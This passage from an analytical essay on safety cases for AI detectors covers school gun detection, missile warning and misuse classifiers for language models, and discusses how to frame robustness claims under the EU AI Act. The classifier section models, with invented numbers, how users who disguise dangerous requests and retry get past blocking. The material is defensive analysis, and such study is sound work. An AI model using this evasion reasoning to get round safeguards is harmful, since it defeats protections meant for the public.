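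A separate program that monitors the detector's output could reduce these misses. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests such a monitor in a driving simulator. It checks whether a pedestrian detector stays confident about each nearby pedestrian in at least 90 percent of video frames. The detector broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenes, and the monitor flagged 29 of them. In the other two, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A similar monitor would help when a gun detector briefly loses a gun it has already detected, but probably not when it classifies the gun as a phone from the start. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 easy scenes. Yang and Wang regard this as strong evidence of reliability, but their own calculation allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent, which would mean 18 false alarms a day if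 the monitor checked 500 harmless scenes.

Deliberate concealment is much harder to defend against. Suppose one person a year brings a gun and tries to keep it out of sight, and succeeds 95 percent of the time. No better training would help, because a camera can't see through a coat. For any harm, the expected number of cases a year is

r + a·s,

where r is the number that arise naturally, a is the number of deliberate attempts and s is the share that succeed. For missed guns this gives 0.02 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.97 a year. Cutting the natural miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the total by only 2 percent. The district should therefore make no claim about hidden guns, and parents should hear this before they hear about the 90 percent.

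To test deliberate triggering, testers staged 300 pranks with umbrellas, phones and toys, and three would have brought the police. At that 1 percent success rate, students who try 30 such pranks a year would cause 0.3 wrongful calls. Adding the limit of 1 for natural events gives a total of 1.3 a year.

This sum assumes that each prank has the same small chance of success, whatever happened to the one before. A reusable exploit removes that assumption. In a second test, ten teams of students each had 40 hours to find a trick that reliably brought the police, and one team found a way of holding a black water bottle that worked 80 percent of the time. If one group a year makes a serious effort, the chance of an exploit is about 10 percent a year (though one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1 to about 45 percent). Once the trick is on social media, students try it ten times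 a week until somebody stops it. With h for the yearly chance of an exploit, b for the attempts per week that follow, t for the weeks until it stops working and s′ for its success rate, the total becomes

r + a·s + h·b·t·s′.

If fixing the problem takes four school weeks, the last term is 0.1 × 10 × 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, more than twice the sum of the other terms. The average of 4.5 wrongful calls a year is misleading because the district expects about 1.3 in nine years out of ten and about 33 in the other. In such a bad year, the police would probably stop believing the alerts long before the last wrongful call, and then they might respond slowly to a real gun.

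Speed of response matters most here. If the district can stop the trick in two school days, t falls to 0.4 and the last term to 0.32. The quickest fix is to tell reviewers to reject anything that looks like the bottle, but an attacker could then hide a gun by making it look like the bottle. The same person therefore has to approve both changes.

The human check deserves much of the credit for these figures, because it rejected all 24,000 flags in the trial. It has limits that the district must test:

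- Reviewers see the same image as the software. If bad light makes a drill look like a pistol, both may be wrong, and their error rates can't simply be multiplied.
- A reviewer who has rejected thousands of harmless objects in a row may reject the first real gun. Inserting test images helps to measure this, but it also makes guns more common than they really are, and so probably keeps reviewers more alert than usual.
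- Somebody can swamp them. If one reviewer needs 30 seconds per image, 100 pranks at lunchtime would delay the last image by 50 minutes.
- A correct decision has to reach everyone who saw the alert. At Kenwood High School it did not.

The finished case would make these claims.

| Part of the case | Claim | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural false alarms | At most one wrongful call a year | New software or cameras, or a second wrongful call within a year |
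| Natural misses | At least 85 percent of openly carried guns lead to a police call | New software or cameras, or any missed gun |
| Deliberate concealment | None | A new measure, such as bag searches |
| Deliberate triggering | Staff stop any known trick within two school days | A slower response in a drill or a real incident |

The claim about triggering concerns the district's response, because the second test had already shown that a determined group can find an exploit.

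Even if all these claims hold, the district would still have to argue that the guns the detector finds outweigh the confrontations it causes. The detector would find about 0.23 guns a year (0.18 carried openly and 0.05 that their owners had tried to hide) and cause up to 1.6 wrongful calls, or up to about seven for every gun. A school without a detector has no wrongful calls of this kind, so the district can't argue that the detector adds no new harm. It also can't count every gun found as a shooting prevented.

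### Missile warning

Missile-warning systems have produced many false alarms, so operators can count those caused by sunlight or research rockets and make a claim about how often they occur. Records of real attacks are scarce, and no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure how often a system would miss one. Past nuclear crises are too few to test AI systems on, and Su and colleagues report a common concern that there are also too few for training.

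The evidence about misses therefore has to come from physics, simulations and other countries' test launches, and the case depends mostly on the argument that a real attack would look similar. A test launch is usually one missile from a familiar site. An attacker could launch hundreds, use decoys and try to blind the satellites beforehand. According to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, current warning systems detect launches with rule-based AI, whose rules people write by hand, and human operators validate the results. A good reason to be slow to replace these systems is that engineers can trace their rules from a missile's heat to an alarm, which is much harder with a learned network.

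Multiplying the frequency of attacks by their chance of success makes little sense here, because the frequency is the probability of nuclear war, which depends partly on what the enemy thinks of the detector. An enemy with a working exploit would keep it secret and might need it only once, so the defender would have no earlier incidents to learn from and no time to issue a fix. No team of testers can match the resources of a state. A claim that the detector resists attack would have to rest on a list of the attack methods considered, with an acknowledgement that others may exist.

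The remaining protection is to limit what an alarm is allowed to trigger. Waiting for detonations before ordering a launch, as Soviet procedure required, makes a false alarm much less dangerous, whether the sun or an enemy caused it. It also makes a state more vulnerable to a real first strike. Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing such a strike can drive states to adopt more automation, which would make the safety case depend more on the part with the least evidence.

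### Classifiers that block misuse

Companies that run language models use classifiers to block requests for things like help with weapons. Data are plentiful, but nearly all the false alarms come from harmless users, who make up nearly all of the user base, while most of the misses come from the few people who keep trying until something works.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives a billion harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks one in 1,000, or a million a day. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 100,000 harmless requests would find about 100 that were wrongly blocked, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The company could support a claim about a rate like this in a day and renew it every week.

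Suppose that 1,000 people a day ask openly for something dangerous and the classifier misses 1 percent of their requests, so ten people succeed. Another 100 people disguise their requests. Each disguise has a 2 percent chance of working, and each person tries 200 different ones, so about 98 people succeed. The people using disguises are about nine-tenths of those who get an answer, though they are only about a tenth of those who ask. Halving the success rate of each disguise to 1 percent would still let about 87 of the 100 through. Limiting each person to ten tries would let only about 18 through, even if the success rate stayed at 2 percent.

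The company should therefore state its claim about misses in terms of the effort needed to cause them, such as the hours it takes a skilled tester to find a method that works on many different requests. A miss rate can't replace this measure, because retraining can raise the effort without measurably changing the rate of natural misses, as in Redwood Research's experiment. The company has an advantage over the school district because it records every attempt, can ban accounts and can update every copy of the classifier at once. These measures shorten the time an exploit works if somebody notices it, but an undetected attacker who tells nobody may keep using it for months.

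### One robustness argument or two

Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity artificial, and the Act's history partly supports them. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, on which the Act builds, treated resilience to attacks as part of technical robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity only when it wrote the first draft of the Act. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act still covers both accidental and deliberate causes. A certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act, which is legally puzzling because the AI Act seems to use the word more narrowly.

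There are also practical reasons to make a single argument covering both sources. An attacker can exploit the same weakness that causes accidents, as when an intruder waits for fog or a prankster copies a pose from the news. After an incident, investigators may never learn whether it was an accident or an attack. A defence against one source can also increase the risk from the other. Adversarial training can make a detector worse in fog, and telling reviewers to ignore a water bottle can help somebody hide a gun. If separate teams write separate arguments, each can improve its own figures at the other's expense, and neither may cover cases such as a picture hanging across the road.

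Supporters of separate arguments can accept all of this and still object that the two claims measure different things. A failure rate is a probability, while an attacker's effort is measured in time and skill. To combine them, the writers must guess how often people will attack and how often they will succeed, and the school example shows how quickly such guesses can go wrong. A single score also lets strong evidence hide weak evidence. Twelve thousand quiet school-days look impressive beside ten teams of students, but they provide no evidence about pranks. The two claims also call for different disclosure, since a district should publish its failure rates but keep the details of a working exploit to a few people until it has a fix.

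A safety case can split the evidence without splitting the responsibility. The objections to a single score and the warnings about gaps and trade-offs are both convincing, but they concern different parts of the case. The best arrangement is probably one case with one owner and one list of dangerous situations that gives each situation's natural frequency and an estimate of how easily somebody could produce it on purpose. The claim about the rate of natural failures and the claim about resistance to attack then keep their own evidence and expiry dates. A reviewer can check that the two claims are separate by setting aside every result from ordinary operation and seeing whether any reason remains to believe the claim about attackers.
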